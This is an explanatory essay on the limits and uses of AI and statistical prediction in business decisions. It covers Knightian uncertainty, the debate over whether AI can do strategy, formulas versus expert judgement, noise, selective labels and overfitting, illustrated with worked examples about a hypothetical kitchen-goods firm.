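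Knight described three situations. In the first, people can calculate the chances from general principles, as with a fair die. In the second, they can learn the chances only by counting many similar cases, as life insurers do. In the third, they have only estimates, because there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight placed most business decisions in the third group because they were "far too unique, generally speaking, for any sort of statistical tabulation" to give guidance.

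In Knight's theory, profit goes to those who act when the odds can't be measured. If everyone can measure a risk, firms can insure against it and competitors will price it accurately, so nobody earns an unusual profit by taking it. By the same reasoning, if an AI model can forecast the outcome of a decision well, rivals with similar models can too, so the decision is unlikely to earn an unusual profit.

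Townsend and colleagues read Knight as saying that the future is partly undetermined, because people make free choices and the world changes as they do. On this reading, which the usual summary leaves out, uncertainty isn't simply missing information that more data could supply. Townsend and colleagues also draw on a point Knight took from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that a tiny error about the present can grow into an enormous error about the future.

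In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to AI. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems: actor ignorance (people lack relevant facts), practical indeterminism (the outcome isn't settled yet), agentic novelty (people do things nobody has done before) and competitive recursion (rivals react to one another's moves). They argue that AI's advantage in prediction depends on whether it can handle these problems, and that some parts of them are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to let the process run.

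Competitive recursion is the easiest of the four to see in a shop. Suppose the kitchen firm's model shows that few sellers offer a silicone baking mat, and three rivals with similar software find the same gap. All four launch in the same month, and the gap closes. The data were accurate when each firm looked at them, and better data wouldn't have helped, because the outcome depended on what the other three would do with the same forecast.

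Knight's objection is strong against a model that gives a number for anything it is asked about, but weaker against the use of records as such. His "generally speaking" allows for exceptions, and a firm that makes 520 small launches a year is a plausible one. The firm can also check whether a classification is valid. If the launches it labelled as 45% chances last year succeeded about 45% of the time, the label was good enough to bet on. The objection still fully applies to decisions where nobody can run that check.

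*Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) replied to Townsend and colleagues' article on computable futures, which had circulated before its journal issue came out. Townsend and colleagues had used Knightian uncertainty to set limits on AI, and the reply argues that AI changes the concept itself. A modest version of that argument is easy to defend, because whether a decision has "no valid basis" for classification depends partly on the tools available. Before insurers had tables of deaths by age, a single life looked too individual to price. Software that can compare thousands of product descriptions may likewise find usable classes where a manager in 1921 would have seen only unique cases. This moves Knight's boundary but doesn't remove it, since no tool can classify a decision that a rival hasn't yet made.

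### The argument from flight

Knight argues that the odds may not exist, while Felin and Holweg argue that even well-supported odds may be a bad guide, because the most valuable decisions begin with a belief that the evidence contradicts.

On the standard view, a rational person's belief should be as strong as the data behind it. Felin and Holweg say that AI systems work on the same principle, which they call data–belief symmetry. It works well for routine decisions, where the aim is to avoid surprises. But someone who believes only what the data support has no reason to look for data that don't exist yet. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge requires data–belief asymmetry, in which a person holds a belief ahead of the evidence, works out a causal theory of how it could be true, and runs experiments based on that theory to produce the missing data.

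"Theory Is All You Need" uses powered flight as its main example of past evidence pointing the wrong way. Around 1900, a careful reader of the evidence would have concluded that people would never fly, because inventors had tried for centuries and failed. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, and that the heaviest birds either take off with difficulty or can't fly at all. The physicist Lord Kelvin had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896, and in October 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd. The New York Times then estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December.

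Wilbur Wright joked in 1900 about being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", but what the brothers did with that belief matters more. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes and angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied birds, as LeConte had, but looked at how birds position their wings in a turn rather than at their weight. Birds provided evidence for both sides of the argument about human flight, and judging which measurements were relevant required a theory of how flight works.

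A model can be accurate about every past case a business has recorded and still miss the variable that matters, because nobody thought to record it. Felin and Holweg add, in an argument close to Knight's, that if every firm buys the same prediction tools, the firms will tend to reach the same conclusions and none will gain an advantage from the tools.

They admit the example's main limit, which is that they chose it knowing how it ended. They also accept that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or wrong. Langley also believed in flight, and Lilienthal died pursuing it, so belief against the evidence can't be what set the Wrights apart. The Wrights' cheap, targeted tests are a more likely explanation, and a firm can copy that method without first deciding that the experts are mistaken. The argument therefore supports small experiments on unlikely ideas much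 better than large bets on them.

### Replies from the 2026 debate

Several scholars in the Strategy Science debate responded directly to the argument. Karim Lakhani of Harvard disputes its history, saying that the Wrights built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. He says most innovation similarly recombines what people already know, which AI can do on a larger scale. The brothers' request to the Smithsonian for records of past attempts fits his account. Lakhani also argues that AI should be compared with the expert the firm would otherwise ask, rather than with a perfect reasoner. In a German study of dental diagnosis led by his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of the cases they should have caught.

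Csaszar replies in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that people, too, learn only from past experience, so learning from the past doesn't by itself rule out forward-looking ideas. AI also needn't work the way people do, just as a dishwasher needn't wash plates the way a person does. Chess programs combine a rough evaluation of each position with a search through a huge number of moves, and Csaszar expects AI systems to search through combinations of products and markets in the same way.

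Teppo Felin answers that recombination explains too little. The number of possible combinations is astronomical and nearly all are useless, so Felin thinks it takes a theory to pick out the few worth trying. Felin supports this with a thought experiment in which a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Researchers in Zurich have since trained models only on texts written before cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, and Felin regards these models as a real version of the test. Felin asserts in an essay that such models can't reason about the future, but describes no trial in which they failed to do so.

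Felin and Holweg's claim that language models don't reason or produce new knowledge no longer holds for current systems. They were describing the models of early 2024 and allowed that later ones might differ. Their point about evidence still applies, because even a system that reasons well has no records of how customers respond to a product that nobody has sold. Nobody will have that evidence until someone runs the experiment.

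Csaszar partly agrees. A chess program improves because every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw, but strategy has no such signal. He says AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. They would need standard forecasting tasks, such as predicting how product launches turn out, and blind comparisons of plans by people and machines. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes a similar distinction. For routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, AI may be able to learn reliable predictors of success from past data. For decisions that depend on innovation, it isn't clear what would count as a correct example to learn from.

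The participants who disagree about what AI is like inside still mostly agree that it will do best where somebody can check the answers.

### Three decisions, sorted

Csaszar and his three co-authors build that agreement into a framework. Each of the four levels in their scale of strategic reasoning comes with a question:

- **Level 1:** What will happen if the present pattern continues?
- **Level 2:** What happens if we take this familiar action?
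- **Level 3:** What would happen if we did something that has worked elsewhere? Apple asked this when it extended its success with in-house phone chips to laptops.
- **Level 4:** What would have to be true of the world for an entirely new result to be possible?

*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that firms will hand decisions to AI first where its performance is most measurable, whatever the depth of reasoning involved, so AI would not necessarily climb this scale one level at a time. The precedent is algorithmic trading, where competition pushed firms to hand decisions to machines once traders could show on an agreed measure that the machines did better. According to Csaszar and his co-authors, this requires that people can score the decisions often, limit the damage from errors, state what a good result is, and assign responsibility for it.

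The table applies the scale and the four questions to three decisions.

| | Reordering spare parts | Screening ventures | Creating a new kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reasoning | 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| Similar cases | Many for common parts | Many ventures, few big successes | None that match closely |
| Stability | Usually high | Low, as technologies change | Unknown |
| Feedback | Days or weeks | Years | Only after the firm spends money |
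| Effect of the firm's own action | Small | Moderate, through money and advice | Large, since the firm creates the market |

Reordering spare parts comes closest to the conditions that favour a model, and a firm can let software place most orders within a spending limit. Even here, the fourth question needs care because sales records can understate demand. If a pump seal is out of stock for three weeks, the records show no sales, although customers wanted it. A model that treats sales as demand will order fewer seals, which causes more shortages and still lower recorded sales. The firm has to log the requests it couldn't fill. It also needs someone to tell the model when the manufacturer discontinues the pump.

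Venture screening is harder because a few successes earn most of the money. Felin cites Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. These investors became better at predicting outcomes that followed historical patterns, but they favoured companies that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became very large.

In a hypothetical example, a fund makes 100 investments of $1 million each. Using its own judgement, it picks 20 companies that return $3 million each and two that return $50 million each, for a total of $160 million. With a model's help, it picks 30 of the smaller successes and one of the larger, for a total of $140 million. The hit rate rises from 22% to 31%, but the fund earns $20 million less. The partners might be pleased with the higher hit rate for years before noticing the lower return, because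 a difference of one large success could easily be luck.

Felin also cites a 2025 study by Gius, which found that disagreement among the judges of startup competitions was the best predictor of which startups succeeded. As Felin argues, this is evidence against relying on averages. But Gius found the pattern in data on past competitions, so an algorithm could also use it, by rating startups higher when the judges' scores vary more. A fund could use a model to reject proposals with obvious defects and keep part of its money for ventures on which its partners strongly disagree.

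No one has a trustworthy probability of success for the kitchen firm's app-controlled oven. A language model can still criticise the plan and suggest what might go wrong, but a longer list of possible problems doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people who used a language model on a strategic problem considered more factors in less depth, and their foresight didn't improve.

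The firm can do better by dividing the oven into separate problems, as the Wrights did. The supplier has return rates for similar parts, so estimating how often the electronics will fail is close to a level 1 question. A page that takes refundable deposits could test whether owners of the firm's pans will pay $400 for an oven, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Makers of other connected appliances have some evidence about whether people keep using an app after the first month, though it may not transfer to ovens. Only the uncertainty left after these questions is new to the world, and the firm can decide whether to pay for the deposit page without knowing the oven's odds of success.

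## Estimating the odds from past records

When a firm has enough similar cases, as the kitchen firm does for pans and lids, it can turn them into a probability with a spreadsheet:

1. Define the outcome.
2. Choose the reference class.
3. Count the base rate.
4. Pick a few cues, which are facts that the firm has before it decides and that tend to go with success or failure.
5. Decide how much weight to give each cue.
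6. Test the result on later cases.
7. Report a probability.

A "successful launch" needs a definition precise enough that two people going through the same records would reach the same total, such as "earned back its cost, including advertising and returns, within six months." The team should leave out launches less than six months old, since counting them as failures would understate the success rate.

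A narrower reference class matches the proposal more closely but contains fewer cases, so its success rate is less reliable. The kitchen firm's base rate for accessories was 45%, from 36 successes in 80 launches. Suppose the next proposal is a silicone accessory, and seven of the 12 silicone accessories among those 80 succeeded. With only 12 cases, chance alone typically moves that 58% rate by about 14 points. One compromise is to add 20 hypothetical cases to the narrow record at the broader rate, so that nine of them are successes. The estimate is then 16 out of 32, or 50%. The choice of 20 is arbitrary, so the team can try several numbers and keep the one that would have best predicted later launches.

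For the cues, suppose the buyers name four good signs: existing customers have asked for the product, it fits a standard parcel, the supplier has delivered on time before, and no big retailer stocks it. The simplest weighting is to count the signs. The firm can then go back through its 520 launches and see how each count turned out, perhaps like this:

| Good signs | Launches | Successes | Success rate |
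|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 170 | 27 | 16% |
| 2 | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| 3 | 110 | 48 | 44% |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 63% |

A new jar opener with three signs gets 44%. The firm can rank forty proposals and fund the top ten using the count alone, but it needs the percentage to compare with the jar opener's break-even probability.

If the buyers remembered how these launches went when they named the signs, the table makes the signs look better than they are. A fairer test is to rebuild the table from the first nine months of the year and check whether three-sign launches in the last three months also succeeded about 44% of the time. There would be only about 27 of those launches, so chance alone could easily produce a rate of 35% or 53%.

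### Updating on one sign

When a team has only a base rate and one strong piece of evidence, it can combine them with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an outside inventor offers the kitchen firm a gadget, and in a trade association's records 10% of such gadgets succeeded. This inventor has already sold a few hundred at craft fairs. In the records, 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures had similar early sales.

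Out of 1,000 such gadgets, 100 succeed, and 40 of these have the sign. Of the 900 that fail, 90 have it. So 130 gadgets have the sign, and 40 of them succeed:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{sign}) = \frac{0.40\times 0.10}{0.40\times 0.10 + 0.10\times 0.90} = \frac{0.04}{0.13} \approx 31\%.$$

That is three times the base rate, but the gadget is still more likely to fail than to succeed. A firm might answer 40% because that figure seems to describe this particular gadget, but doing so ignores the fact that failures are nine times as common as successes. If the break-even probability is 35%, a firm that answers 40% will accept a bet that loses money on average.

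A second sign can raise the estimate further. The craft-fair sign is four times as common among successes as among failures, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Another sign of the same strength, unrelated to the first, would raise them to 16:9, or 64%. But if the second sign is good online reviews, and craft-fair customers wrote most of them, it largely repeats the first and the estimate should stay close to 31%. Multiplying the odds doesn't account for this overlap, so the team has to check how often the signs occur together.

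### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether experts or formulas predict better from the same information. In the studies he reviewed, the formulas generally did better. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, many of these formulas just counted the factors for and against a diagnosis.

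Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled the research on human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Of the 136 studies, the formula did better in 63, the two tied in 65, and the experts did better in eight. This is a weaker result than the reputation of this research suggests, but a formula that only ties with a specialist still saves the specialist's time. If accuracy carried over directly to the hit rate, a gain of a tenth would raise the smaller launch firm's hit rate from 42% to 46%, the improvement that tripled its profit.

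Formulas are free of noise, and they also give the base rate its proper weight, which people often don't when a vivid case is in front of them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, adds that experts choose cues well but combine them badly. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did predict survival.

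Experts may not notice that they are predicting badly, because their predictions can be self-fulfilling. Dawes's example is a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table, gives it less attention and gets a poor tip.

Dawes's most surprising finding is that the weights hardly matter. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in three of the comparisons Dawes reported, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers fitted the weights in the last column to part of the data and tested them on the rest.

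| Prediction | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all three studies and the fitted weights in the two smaller ones. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to beat equal ones. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per cue, and the Illinois study had nine students per cue. By this rule, the kitchen firm has plenty of launches to fit weights for four signs, but a firm with 30 launches and five signs should just count the signs.

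Equal weights work because a ranking changes little when the weights are slightly wrong, so long as each cue points in the right direction. They do worse if one cue matters far more than the others. The cues also need a common scale, since the sum of a price in dollars and a rating out of five is meaningless.

Dawes also reports a test in which a researcher asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 companies had gone bankrupt within three years of their financial statements. On average, the officers classified 74% of the companies correctly. The ratio of a company's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes singled out this ratio after the results were in, and 60 companies is a small sample. But the officers had the advantage of knowing that exactly half the companies had failed. In ordinary lending far fewer fail, so ignoring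 the base rate does more harm.

### Noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about variation between judgements of the same case. Their best-known example is an audit at an insurance company, which Kahneman describes in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each priced the same realistic cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

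strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, gives the results. When the three researchers asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much expert judgements vary, the median answer was 10%. The median difference between the underwriters was 55%. So if one quoted $10,000, the executives would have expected the other to quote about $11,000, but a typical gap would put the second quote at about $17,600. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. One senior executive at the company put the annual cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both the customers it lost through high quotes and the losses it made on low ones. That is one person's estimate.

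The book separates three sources of this variation. Some underwriters charge more than others across the board (level noise), some react differently to particular cases (pattern noise), and the same underwriter's prices vary from one day to the next (occasion noise). Occasion noise can be large. Behavioral Scientist cites experienced software professionals who estimated the effort for the same task twice and whose two estimates differed by as much as 71%.

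A firm can measure noise without knowing the right answers. The kitchen firm could give three buyers the same 20 proposals and ask each to forecast sales without talking to the others. If the forecasts differ by half, which proposals get funded depends heavily on who reads them. A formula would remove that variation. Averaging several buyers' forecasts is cheaper and would remove part of it. If the buyers' errors are independent, the average of four forecasts has half the noise of one. Neither remedy helps with a mistake that everyone shares.

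### From clinics to companies

Most of this research comes from clinics and universities, and its closest link to business is hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies in which people or formulas combined the same information about applicants. People's predictions were consistently worse, even when they knew the job and the organisation well. The formulas' advantage in predicting job performance was more than 50%, according to the abstract reproduced by Decision Science News. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude that formulas match or beat overall judgement in selecting staff and students, though practitioners seldom use them, and managers who have test scores sometimes overrule the scores.

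Dawes's claim covers comparisons in which the expert and the formula use the same recorded facts, so it doesn't settle which predicts better when a buyer also has unrecorded information. Most of the comparisons also took place in stable environments, as Behavioral Scientist points out, so they provide little evidence about markets that change quickly. The results should transfer well to lending, routine hiring and small repeat launches, but they give much less support to a formula for entering a new country.

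### A model for acquisitions

Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, applied the procedure to corporate acquisitions. Their outcome was how far the buyer's share price moved over the three days around the announcement, compared with what they would have expected without the deal. Their reference class was 13,237 acquisitions that listed American companies completed between 1976 and 2022, excluding financial firms and deals under $10 million. They fitted models with 286 cues to the 10,590 deals up to May 2012, then tested them on the 2,647 later deals.

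The best model was a random forest, which averages the answers of several hundred decision trees. It explained 55% of the variation in the deals used to build it but only 4% in the later ones. An ordinary regression on all 286 cues predicted the later deals less accurately than using the same average for every deal would have. This was a case of overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in the old data. Qu and colleagues point out that forecasts of share returns explain similarly little of the variation and can still make money for fund managers.

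The later deals added $67.5 billion to the buyers' market value. Skipping the 683 deals with a negative forecast would have avoided a combined loss of $13.5 billion, raising the total by 20%. The paper gives no margin of error for the $13.5 billion estimate, and a few very large buyers could account for much of it.

The model correctly predicted whether the share price would rise or fall in 57.8% of the later deals, but predicting a rise every time would have been right in 57.6%. Qu and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with 50% for a coin toss and 51.8% for the share of rises in the earlier deals. The forecasts did contain some information, since the share price rose in 60% of the deals with a positive forecast, against 50% of those with a negative one.

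Despite the summary in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the paper doesn't show that models predict better than managers, because it contains no forecasts by managers. It does contain some evidence in the managers' favour. The model forecast an average return of 0.66% for the deals managers made, compared with 0.59% if the same buyers had bought companies similar to the real target and 0.56% if they had bought companies picked at random.

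A more serious doubt is whether announcement returns show how well an acquisition will turn out. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, found no correlation between announcement returns and later results. A simple model using standard facts available on the announcement day predicted those results reasonably well. According to Ben-David's post about the paper, more than 92% of acquisition studies in top journals use the announcement return to evaluate deals. Qu and colleagues accept that the market's reaction may reflect investors' mood more than lasting value, but argue that it is still worth predicting because investors often have information that managers lack. A board that mainly wants to know whether a purchase will pay off should still fit its model to later results.

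### How records mislead

The kitchen firm's table of good signs covers only the proposals that the team funded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains how this affects a model. Let *X* be the recorded features of a proposal, *Y* = 1 a success and *D* = 1 a decision to fund it. The team wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a proposal with these features would succeed. A model fitted to the records estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of success among proposals with these features that the team chose to fund.

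The success rate among funded products can be very different from the rate among all proposals. Suppose the firm gets 400 proposals a year from new suppliers. The buyers ask for samples and fund the 40 that impress them most, and 20 of these succeed. The records then show a 50% success rate for new suppliers, compared with 28% for other launches, so a model would strongly recommend new suppliers. But if only 15% of the 360 rejected products would have succeeded, the rate across all 400 proposals is 18.5%. The recorded rate is higher because the buyers inspected the samples before choosing, and nobody recorded those inspections.

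The same thing happens wherever a decision determines who gets a chance to succeed or fail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. With no assumptions about the 360 rejected products, the success rate for new suppliers could be anywhere from 5%, if all of them would have failed, to 95%, if all would have succeeded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for cases where the decision maker saw information that the records lack. The data then narrow the answer to a range, and getting a single figure requires assuming that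 no such hidden information affected the choice. Another option, from the 2018 paper, is to trust the experts on cases where they are very confident and learn from recorded outcomes for the rest. If every buyer always rejects glass knives, the model treats them as failures, which works only if the buyers are right.

The firm can also pay to collect the missing information. It could fund one borderline proposal a week by lottery, or run small pre-order tests on a random sample of rejected proposals. After a year, it would have about 50 outcomes from proposals chosen at random rather than by the buyers' preferences.

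Selective labels also distort comparisons between people and models. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. If the buyers are excellent at spotting terrible products, those products are rejected and never enter the records. The buyers' ratings of the remaining launches may then have little relationship with success, which makes the buyers look useless even though they screened well. Dawes's Oregon comparison has this weakness, since only students the committee had admitted received faculty ratings. The committee's 0.19 is also based on just 23 students.

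Failures can also disappear from the records after the decision. Suppose the kitchen firm pulled another 20 accessories in their first weeks and deleted them from its catalogue. Its base rate for accessories would then be 36 out of 100, or 36%, but the surviving records would give 45%. Records from outside the firm have similar gaps. A supplier's case studies rarely include customers who gave up, and the acquisitions data cover only completed deals, although in the later period the researchers also found 77 that buyers had announced and then abandoned.

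The opposite problem is using information recorded after the decision. Suppose staff update a database column for advertising spending during each launch. Products that sell well in their first month get more advertising, so the column partly records the success that the model is supposed to predict. The model will look excellent on past launches and fail on new ones, because that money hasn't been spent when the firm has to decide. Customer ratings, stock reorders and a "bestseller" tag cause the same problem. Testing on later launches won't expose the mistake if their records have the same late entries. The team can avoid it by saving a dated copy of each proposal on the day of the decision and fitting the model only to those copies.

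## Testing the model against a simple rule

A firm that compares its model only with the people who used to make the decisions can overpay for it, because a simple rule might do nearly as well for free. At the smaller launch firm, a model that costs $100,000 a year raises the hit rate from 42% to 46%, which adds $200,000 a year. Suppose a rule that counts good signs would have reached 45% on its own. The model then adds only one percentage point, worth $50,000 a year, so the firm loses $50,000 a year by buying it instead of using the rule.

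When a firm compares the model with intuition, the measured benefit includes the consistency that any written rule would bring. To find out whether the model's extra detail is worth paying for, the firm also has to compare the model with a good simple rule.

### Fitting the past too closely

Extra detail can make forecasts worse. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) demonstrate this in *The bias bias* with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted a series of curves to 50 randomly chosen days. The simplest was a straight line, which has two parameters (numbers estimated from the data). The most flexible had 13, enough to bend with each warm or cold spell.

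Each added parameter made the curve fit the 50 days more closely. When Brighton and Gigerenzer tested the curves on the days they had left out, the error fell at first and then rose as parameters were added, and curves with few or a moderate number of parameters predicted best. The most flexible curves had fitted chance variation in those 50 days. This problem, called overfitting, also ruined the 286-cue regression on acquisitions.

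The method that does best on the data used to build it can be the wrong choice. In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins describes a contest to predict school drop-out rates. A regression was right 72% of the time on the half of the data used to fit it, and a rule that based each prediction on the single best cue was right 65% of the time. On the other half, the regression fell to 54% and the rule to 60%.

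After Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak, its engineers raised the number of variables from 45 to 160. According to Gigerenzer's 2021 slides, its forecasts of the share of doctor visits due to flu were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points. Repeating the previous week's figure gave an average error of 0.20 points.

### Bias, variance and the number of cases

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

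$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible noise}.$$

An analyst could in principle draw many samples of past cases, fit the same method to each, and compare the forecasts. Bias is the distance between the average forecast and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around that average. Irreducible noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available facts, which is different from the noise in people's judgements.

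*Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) illustrates bias and variance, two sources of prediction error, with two darts players. One player's darts land close together, a little below and to the right of the bull's eye, while the other's are centred on the bull's eye but scattered over the board. The first player is biased but still scores better. A rule with a fixed cut-off resembles the first player because it estimates nothing from the sample and so has no variance. A complex model usually has less bias and more variance.

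Suppose the kitchen firm wants to forecast how many units of a new pan it will sell in the first week. The noise variance is 100, so even a perfect forecast typically misses by ten pans. A model with ten parameters has no bias, but estimating each parameter from *n* past launches adds 100/*n* to the error, or 1,000/*n* in all. A rule with one parameter adds only 100/*n*. Because it ignores the other cues, though, it is typically three pans off however many launches the firm has recorded, which adds a squared bias of 9. The two methods are equally accurate when

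$$\frac{1000}{n} = 9 + \frac{100}{n},$$

which gives *n* = 100.

| Past launches | Extra error of the model | Extra error of the rule | Total error of the model | Total error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 13 | 140 | 113 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 | 120 | 111 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 9.25 | 102.5 | 109.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.1 | 101 | 109.1 |

With 25 launches, the rule's total error is 19% lower than the model's. With 1,000 launches, the model has the lower total error, but only by 7%, because most of the remaining error is noise that neither method can remove.

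The crossing point depends heavily on how accurate the rule is. The model would need 900 launches to catch up if the rule were typically one pan off instead of three, but only 25 if it were six pans off. Twice as much noise would double the number in each case. Only launches that still describe the market count, so a firm with 520 on record may have just 80 useful ones if its customers changed in the autumn. That is one way to understand Gigerenzer's claim that complex algorithms need a stable world.

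The firm can also combine the two methods. If the rule's cue is one of the ten in the model, the simple average of the two forecasts at 100 launches has an extra error of 5.5, compared with 10 for either alone. Averaging halves the rule's bias and removes about two thirds of the model's variance. The 20 hypothetical cases that the firm added to its record of silicone accessories similarly add a little bias but greatly reduce variance. Many machine-learning methods have this kind of trade-off built in, so a well-made model can outperform a rule with fewer launches than this example suggests.

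Crossing points also appear in real data. Simonoff and two co-authors compared logistic regression, a fairly simple formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with decision trees, which can capture more complicated patterns. Regression was more accurate with smaller training sets, and trees were more accurate with larger ones.

### The nine-month rule

Two professors, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, were annoyed that managers wouldn't use better models. Their 2008 study, the best-known business test of a simple rule, covered an airline, a clothing retailer and an online CD shop. Each company wanted to know which past customers would buy again, so that it could stop sending offers to the rest. The standard research tool for this was the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out. The airline's managers instead classed customers as inactive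 if they had bought nothing for nine months, and as active otherwise. The CD shop's managers used a six-month cutoff.

According to Brighton and Gigerenzer, the professors fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and then tested both methods on the next 40 weeks.

| Company | Managers' rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | 83% correct | 75% correct |
| Airline | 77% correct | 74% correct |
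| Online CD shop | 77% correct | 77% correct |

The rule used one fact about each customer and did at least as well as the model. The model was better, however, at forecasting total purchases across all customers, which a firm needs to plan its stock. Gigerenzer adds that later tests at a dozen other companies had the same result as those at the first three.

An important strength of the design is that the cut-offs came from experienced managers, not from a search through the test data. The scoring is more doubtful because counting correct labels treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A catalogue might cost $1 to send and bring in $20 of profit if it prompts an order. The break-even probability is then 5%, so a customer with a 10% chance of ordering is worth a catalogue even though "inactive" is the more likely label. A model that gives a probability for each customer can therefore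 be useful even if it labels fewer customers correctly than the rule. To be similarly useful, the rule would need a table of how often customers returned after three, six or nine months without ordering.

Other researchers question whether the comparison used a strong enough model. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017), a conference presentation, accepts that standard models of this type haven't beaten managers' rules, and suggests that this may be because they ignore direct marketing and regular buying patterns. Under a nine-month rule, a customer who buys a winter coat every November looks inactive by September, and a model that recognised yearly habits could avoid this mistake. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* reports that the model's forecasts beat the rules. It tested several ways of estimating the model on four tasks, including identifying active customers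 and predicting when each customer would next buy. The model's poor results in 2008 therefore don't apply to every version and every task.

Artinger, von Wangenheim and Gigerenzer (2018) compared the rule with stronger methods. According to Gigerenzer's slides, the simple rule outperformed machine-learning algorithms on average across 60 studies. A talk abstract, *Prediction with Smart Data*, describes a comparison on 60 data sets from business, weather, sports and medicine. In many of them, the time since the last event predicted better than complex algorithms, and giving the algorithms more variables didn't improve them. "Many" could mean fewer than half, and an average can hide large losses in particular businesses.

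The abstract attributes the result mainly to the strength of that one cue and less to small samples. In terms of the pan example, the rule's bias is close to zero, so a complex model would gain little even from a very large number of cases. A firm can check this by removing every cue but the best one from its model and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

### Choosing between two applicants

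Hiring gives a cleaner test because the researchers worked out both methods in full. In *Ecological Rationality*, Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019) used records of 236 people an airline had hired. Each person had scores for mental ability and conscientiousness and a rating from an unstructured interview, and supervisors rated their work after about three months. The task was to predict which of two people would get the higher supervisor rating.

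The rule, called Δ-inference, compares the two applicants on the most informative cue first. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the rule picks the higher scorer and ignores the other cues. Otherwise it moves to the next cue. Suppose the threshold is ten points and the applicants score 116 and 102 on mental ability. The rule picks the first applicant without using the interview score, on which the second did slightly better. Logistic regression would weight all three scores and add them up.

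Luan and colleagues drew samples of 30, 100 and 1,000 pairs. They used between half and four fifths of each sample to estimate the thresholds, cue order and weights, and the rest to test the predictions. The rule was more accurate than the model in all nine combinations of sample size and split, most clearly in the small samples. It needed fewer than 1.5 cues on average, which would save an employer many interviews. Three machine-learning methods were also no more accurate than the rule.

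Neither method predicted well. Accuracy stayed below 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The interview ratings had almost no relationship with later performance, so a method that seldom used them had an advantage. The largest samples also hold less information than their size suggests, because 1,000 pairs drawn from 236 people use each person eight or nine times. Regression therefore never had the many independent cases that would favour it.

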